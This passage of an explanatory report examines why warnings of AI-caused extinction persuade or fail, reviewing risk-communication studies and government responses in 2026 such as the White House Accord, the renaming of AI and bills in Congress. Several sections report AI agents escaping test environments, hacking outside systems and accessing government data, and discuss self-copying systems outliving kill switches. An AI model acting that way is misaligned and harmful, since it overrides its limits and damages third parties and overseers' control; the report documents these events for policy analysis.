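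Counting the 41 measures as votes against superintelligence would therefore be a mistake, even though AI companies need data centers to build it. The measures did give people something definite to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Residents of a town with a measure on the ballot could at least stop one data center, although its developer might build it in the next county.

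## Why extreme AI futures are hard to explain to non-specialists

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few rank it among the most important issues. One possible reason is that the warnings are hard to take in. They assign a probability to something that has never happened and describe a danger that an ordinary person can do little about. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, but mostly on other topics, and only a few experiments have tested warnings about AI.

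### What "more than 10%" means

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If the yearly risk *p* is constant, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 90% when *p* is about 1.05%. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans, or 0.012%, die on the roads each year. Taken literally, Hubinger's 10% minimum implies that an American's yearly risk of dying from AI is almost 90 times the risk of dying on the roads.

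But officials get the road figure by counting deaths, and next year's total will probably be similar. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment of how likely extinction is, which nobody can measure by counting. People can check the quality of some such judgments. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can score a single forecast of extinction this way.

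The constant rate is also a simplification. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so he presumably expects most of the danger later. If there were no risk for five years, a 10% total would mean about 2.1% a year for the five years after that. "More than 10%" is also only a minimum, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

Specialists' judgments vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, and a journalist could honestly quote either figure. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) argues that researchers can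 still study an event that has never happened, for example by testing parts of the mechanism that could cause it. But he wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds, and social media posts that give a number seldom include either.

### Why people may accept the risk and still put it sixth

People can believe that human extinction is fairly likely without wanting governments to make it their top priority. In 2022, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction from any cause (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). The median estimate of the risk this century was 5%, but the median respondent said the risk would have to reach 30% to become society's top priority. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

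When asked only about extinction, 63% of the Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments. Another 251 Americans ranked it sixth among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A campaigner who cites only the first result will overestimate how much people would give up to reduce that risk.

Specialists often justify giving extinction risk a higher priority by its expected value, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by how much is at stake. In a study of 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues taught some participants this method in 10 to 15 minutes, and 85% of those trained solved at least two of three practice problems. On a scale from −3 (put current issues first) to +3 (put extinction first), the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68. The training lowered the median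 estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

In another experiment, with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Those people then set a lower threshold for human extinction, 9.5% instead of 20%, but the question had no detectable effect on their priorities. Getting people to think more carefully about the numbers therefore seems a poor way to persuade them, at least in one sitting. These experiments concerned extinction in general, and people might answer differently about a specific cause such as AI.

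Specialists and the public may also mean different things when they call extinction terrible. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction destroys the whole human future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans to make a similar comparison between catastrophes that kill nobody, 80% of people and everyone, with each participant randomly assigned to one of five versions of the question. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

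| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of those who would die, and on that view extinction is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. A speaker who cares mainly about future generations therefore has to mention them. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that a short text can change a moral judgment. But they did not have to pay for anything or choose a policy, and Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that priorities are harder to change.

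### Science fiction

Films give people a ready picture of AI turning against its makers. In the summer of 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, refusing to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and by naming it she explained her objection to people who had never heard of alignment. Senator Richard Blumenthal had to counter the association with films when he told a hearing that the prospect of AGI was "very far from science fiction". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes both remarks.

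In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films lead audiences to dismiss an AI takeover as fiction, like superhero villains. Films can also mislead people about how a takeover would happen. After hearing Coxon's *Terminator* comparison, a viewer who thinks armed humanoid robots are decades away may wrongly conclude that the danger is too.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories about AI are based on novelists' speculation instead of the technology. Their complaint is plausible, but interviews with experts cannot measure what the public believes. Yet *The Day After*, a fictional 1983 television film about nuclear war, drew a huge American audience and raised concern about the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered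 bombed cities from the Second World War. They may be right that people have no such memories to relate to AI, but they developed this explanation after the event and from a single film. A fair test would give randomly chosen people the same warning with and without a film comparison.

A related worry is that verbs like "think" and "decide" make software seem like a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such wording on 718 Americans, who read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". For 12 of the 13 opinions measured, the combined results favored little or no effect of the wording. Avoiding human-like verbs may still make writing more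 accurate, but a single article that uses them is unlikely to change many opinions.

### From "smarter than us" to "everyone dies"

Short warnings often go straight from a very intelligent machine to human extinction, and a listener who knows that clever people do not usually rule the world can reasonably ask what happens in between. The machine would need a goal that conflicts with people's survival, a way to escape control and the means to kill on an enormous scale, and people would have to fail to stop it. Even a terrible pandemic might not cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

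Davila Montenegro objects to treating evidence about a cyberattack as evidence about extinction. Each step from one to the other needs its own argument. If there are five steps and someone gives each a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 10%, even though each step looked more likely than not. Skeptics sometimes list many steps, guess a low probability for each and multiply them to get a tiny total. That can mislead too, because the steps may be linked. An AI capable enough to escape its developers would probably also be good at evading the people sent to stop it.

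A speaker can fill the gap with a detailed story, but the details can make the story sound more likely than it is, and they also make it easier to refute. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a California earthquake that causes a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake story cannot be more likely, because every such flood is also a flood in North America. It sounds more likely because it supplies a cause. A story in which an AI orders a virus from a particular laboratory can persuade in the same way, and a skeptic who shows that the laboratory would refuse may seem to have ruled out the danger altogether.

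The expected speed of AI progress is also hard to imagine. If an ability doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in the first year and about a thousandfold in five years. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line would expect only sixteenfold growth by then. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people made this mistake. Correcting it does not show that AI abilities will keep doubling.

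A speaker with an hour can explain many of these steps. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Beforehand and afterwards, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

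About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The 15 people who knew a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of thinking about extinction for an hour and then answering the same questions again. The attendees had chosen to come, and their initial median answer was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, possibly because some unconvinced listeners left early. Soares also both gave the talk and co-authored the study. Nobody measured whether the change lasted. Newcomers are plausibly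 easier to persuade, but a randomized experiment would have to confirm it.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This study had no separate control group either, and the questions about testing and loss of control differed before and after the reading, so some of the shift on testing may come from the change in questions. The clearest change was in answers to the question about society, which was the same both times. Readers may come away with a worse general opinion of AI without accepting the particular mechanism described in the articles.

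### What shortening removes

In the November dispute over Amodei's views, a position on delegating tasks turned into "surrendering human free will". The change is easier to follow in stages:

1. People will want AI to handle some tasks where lives are at stake.
2. AI should make decisions where it does better than people.
3. People should give AI authority over society.
4. Humans should surrender their free will.

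Each line could pass for a loose summary of the one before, but the last has little to do with the first. People tend to drop conditions such as "some tasks" when they summarize, because a sentence still makes sense without them. The original speaker then has to repeat the final version to deny it.

Davila Montenegro describes a similar change in Coxon's warning. Coxon reported a belief that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which people can repeat as a prediction that it will. Marcus (2026) responds to this firmer version in his title, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In the text he is more careful, calling some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative, and he complains that the media rarely distinguish the two.

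Researchers also simplify their findings when they summarize them. Kestin and Soares write in their abstract that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Their survey offered ranges instead of exact numbers, and the median moved from the 40 to 60% range to the next range up. The mean rose by only six points. A summary such as "a Harvard audience sees a 70% chance of extinction" would also leave out that the estimate included disempowerment and assumed that companies go unimpeded.

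The word "superintelligence" has become less useful since September, when the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. An American who hears a call to ban superintelligence might now reasonably think it means chatbots. Speakers can avoid some of this confusion by describing the AI they mean in the phrase they expect others to quote. "AI that nobody can switch off" is harder to misread than "superintelligence", though this advice comes from common sense, not an experiment.

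### Fear with nothing to do

After Coxon's posts, a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini had no good answer, and she blamed Coxon because he had not pointed to a project that someone could shut down or a leader who ought to resign. She expected his warning to cause more anxiety than change.

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed a theory of how people respond to warnings. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) proposes that people first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. People who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger. When the threat outweighs their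 confidence in a remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is manipulating them. Witte calls the point where people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear the critical point.

In her skin cancer example, a person who feels at risk and trusts sunscreen will wear it, while one who thinks it is too late may stop thinking about cancer. A remedy alone isn't enough either. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and easy, but few people felt threatened and the response was minimal.

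Human extinction from AI seems to be past Witte's critical point, where people perceive a threat as greater than their ability to respond to it. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. On a scale from 1 to 7, another sample rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 and a typical citizen's at 3.0. People therefore think that the risk can be reduced but that they can do little about it themselves.

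Witte's theory fits politics less well than health. She describes angry protest against a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, because it does not protect the protester from an accident. But if only a government can remove a danger, protest may be one of the few ways to control it. A citizen then has to judge whether enough other people would join in. A communicator could help by naming a bill, a legislator and a date, instead of telling people to be concerned.

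Evidence from health campaigns supports giving people something to do, but researchers disagree about whether fear works without it. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles. Fear appeals had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. They worked better when they included a remedy, and the analysis found no conditions in which they backfired. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this with a 2013 analysis of six studies, which found that neither threat nor efficacy had an effect without the other. The larger analysis gives a more reliable average, but the smaller one is closer to Witte's theory.

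Neither analysis concerned a danger that people can reduce only through politics. Researchers also measure attitudes far more often than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

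### Warnings from people who build AI

When someone says a technology may kill everyone but keeps building it, listeners have to work out why. Some suspect the warning is advertising, as Serazio (2026) does in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. The science writer Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of human destruction. Listeners who instead think the speaker is sincere but reckless have little reason to trust the speaker's remedy.

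Distrust of AI developers is common. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. These figures do not show how much distrust weakens a warning, because people who distrust a company may readily believe that its product is dangerous.

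Older experiments suggest that who delivers a message affects how persuasive it is. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles, attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. Trusted sources changed many more opinions at first, but the advantage disappeared within four weeks. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest. By the same reasoning, a researcher who resigns and gives up shares should be more convincing than an executive who stays. The advice to have independent scientists or former employees deliver warnings about AI is a reasonable guess until researchers test it, for example by attributing the same warning to different people.

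### Talking about jobs and children instead

Some campaigners conclude that they should not lead with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organizations that want stronger action on AI, tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages they wrote, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of the six themes.

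The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and respond more readily to things they have experienced. But their test doesn't show why some messages ranked above others, and even the lowest-ranked message can persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can greatly affect the theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist, for example, lowered the average for mental health. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages, such as by signing a petition or calling a legislator.

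The researchers' own focus groups cast some doubt on their advice. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even if a message about jobs did mobilize people, they might demand wage insurance or a shorter working week, neither of which would stop a company from building superintelligence. The test therefore supports talking about jobs to people who want protection for workers, but gives much weaker support for using jobs to win a prohibition.

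Other critics, including Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, share O'Sullivan's objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had already tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned people to see five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to see no headlines.

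Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, as critics claim, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, though the result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest, with 4,800 people. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

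This is the best experimental evidence on any advice to AI communicators, and it suggests that warning about extinction need not make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. But it comes from one brief exposure, and people may react differently after months of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that this evidence leaves open how warnings affect institutions, including what they fund and regulate.

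## What governments did in response

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including both the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments were more interested in competing for the lead in AI. Vice President JD Vance said there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. At the next summit, held in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke on "the rejection of global governance", according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

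### A voluntary accord

Washington had started to examine advanced models before Jacob Coxon resigned. Trump signed an order on AI and security on June 2, 2026, which is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and officials then wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, the most advanced ones. They did not publish it. On September 9, the day after Coxon's first post, advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. Their request, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules.)

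On September 29, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
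2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

Banks use a similar arrangement, but a regulator can fine or close a bank that ignores its auditors. The Accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. "It's almost like a constitution in a way," he said, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Vance also said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the signatories accepted that it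 might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, had written the first draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft around before the executives' lunch with Trump. Semafor and Politico based this account on at most eight unnamed sources between them. Less than two weeks before the lunch, Zuckerberg had argued that customers would discipline careless companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

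Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairmen is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had complained of a "doom loop" in September. On December 3 the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

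| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Accord's dates make it easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors may have to start a month before the minimum standards exist, and they have no deadline to finish. The companies also hire their own auditors. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

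Meanwhile, Trump's language softened. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His policy has changed less than his tone. He had already allowed for one guardrail, a strong president, in his "hoax" posts, and in November he still wanted to manage the risks without new laws.

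None of these federal measures legally requires an AI company to make its models safer. The binding American rules come from states. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Much of the argument in Congress is therefore about whether a federal law should override such state laws.

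### A new name for AI

Trump signed a second document on September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is binding, but only on federal agencies. It orders them to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports and letters, though they do not have to change documents they have already issued. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the switch, so a page that still uses "AI" does not violate it.

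The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including an email spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are until Congress acts.

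The official reason for renaming AI "Super Intelligence" is that "artificial" undersells the technology. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the change an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". If the aim was to rebrand AI, the new name was an odd choice, because campaigners had spent a year asking governments to prohibit superintelligence. On December 4, Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

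Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "superintelligence" and "AI" on the same government pages. A State Department page calls one program the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

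Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, promised on December 1 that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general either. He would reserve it for a model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". That usage is much nearer to what researchers mean, and it shows that a member of Congress now treats superintelligence as something lawmakers may one day have to name in a law.

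### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress were drafting rules for advanced AI well before September. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a framework that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its requirements would increase with the size of the developer and include risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

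Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) adds that the government could order a shutdown. Such a switch would be useful against a system that somebody has noticed misbehaving, but less useful against one that had already copied itself to other people's computers.

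By early December, three broader proposals had overtaken these. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
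| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Official approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, with tests before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator could set them |
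| Status | Revised bill, not law | Introduced, not law | Discussion draft, not law |

The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to loss of control. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and to require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly, although the ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September already covered systems that automate AI research.

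The draft would also require tests before internal use. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The MONITOR Act centers on licensing the release of models, which comes too late to prevent that kind of accident, though a company that expects an inspection later may be more careful earlier. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage it could pay for, but it can do little about a disaster so severe that nobody would be left to sue.

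The draft's weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act was signed. Even if Trump signed it on January 3, 2027, the first day of the next Congress, those measures would begin in July 2028. Sentinel's forecasters expect superhuman AI around 2028.

That early signature is very unlikely. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs in January, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not yet introduced it. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances of getting a hearing. But Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto requires two thirds of both chambers. Only one Republican has signed on to any of the three. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act,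 though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Several sponsors now describe AI in terms that few legislators used in 2023, when Senator Blumenthal steered discussion of Altman's warning about humanity toward jobs. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) asked whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". He wrote that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years" and doubted that all his colleagues had. In the first week of December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to ban superintelligence, which he called an "exploding and dangerous technology". Schiff wants to license AI and Sanders wants to prohibit part of it, so their shared alarm might not produce a majority for either remedy.

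### China, the European Union and Britain

In November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

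The essay gives some reason to doubt the claim that China will race ahead whatever Americans do, but it does not refute it. Such an article can prepare officials for a new policy, but it can also be aimed at foreign readers without committing the government to anything. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that cover a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). A Chinese standards committee had already named loss of human control as a possible future risk in a 2024 safety framework, and the State Council had put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. China's existing binding rules mostly deal with what public chatbots produce and how companies label it.

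The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). These powers come from a binding law, but the Union's July 2025 code of practice for these models is voluntary. It lists loss of control among the main risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Meta, whose chief executive later drafted Trump's Accord, refused to sign the code.

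The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, because their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for a dangerous product but not for an accident during development, when loss of control may be most likely.

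Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but has passed no comparable law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, when more than 100 parliamentarians were backing ControlAI's campaign for binding rules. Members of Parliament debated AI safety that December. Ministers usually reply that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. The medical regulator, for example, would oversee a diagnostic tool. This works reasonably well for hospitals, but no regulator is specifically responsible for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, with the companies' consent.

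### Did the warnings cause any of this?

The September warnings could not have caused anything that happened before them, and they did not necessarily cause what happened afterward.

| Date | Step | Could the September warnings have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump's order on AI and security | No |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | No |
| August 2 | New EU powers | No; a law of 2024 fixed the date |
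| September 10 | Bipartisan Senate safety bill nears introduction | Not the bill; perhaps its timing |
| September 29 | Accord and renaming order | Yes |
| November 3 | China promises faster legislation | Yes, but nothing ties it to them |
| November and December | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | Yes, and so could the elections |

Coxon's posts probably did not prompt the Senate bill, though the dates alone might suggest they did. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Her article appeared less than 33 hours after Coxon's first post, and senators from two parties rarely agree on a text that quickly.

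Congress was also producing AI bills so often that one was bound to follow almost any event. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 had passed a committee, nearly one a week, and that none had reached the House floor by September 17. The number of bills that followed the warnings is therefore poor evidence of the warnings' influence. A change in the bills' content would be better evidence.

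Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have set aside state laws for three years, while none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Obernolte's name is no longer on Trahan's bill, and a Democrat writing alone has less need to offer Republicans a concession on state laws. People outside the negotiations can't easily tell whether Obernolte left because of the change or his leaving made it possible.

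#### Escaped agents

The AI agents' break-ins are the most serious rival explanation for what governments did. They came first, they were actual events rather than forecasts, and the measures reflect them. The Accord specifically mentions models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, which three of its six signatories had reported, as Mascellino notes. It focuses less on extinction, the danger that made Coxon's posts famous. The Kill Switch Act followed the OpenAI hack, and the planned European investigations concern the hacks.

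People who asked for new laws in September usually mentioned both the incidents and the warnings. Schiff wrote on September 13 about that week's "news and warnings" and about developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". Three days later, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together made binding standards necessary (ARI, 2026). These statements are good evidence that people had the warnings in mind, but weaker evidence of their motives, because politicians and campaigners give the reasons they expect to persuade others, and most of these people had already wanted such laws.

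The timing of Trump's agreement with the companies suggests that the warnings had some effect beyond that of the incidents. He made no agreement after the July break-ins, although House members introduced bills within weeks, but he made one within three weeks of Coxon's posts. But reports of new incidents also followed the posts. On September 10, two days after them, Infosecurity Magazine reported another incident at Anthropic, and later that month Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau data and tried to hack an Education Department website. The administration might have called in the executives because of these incidents even if Coxon had never posted.

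#### Elections, China and lobbying

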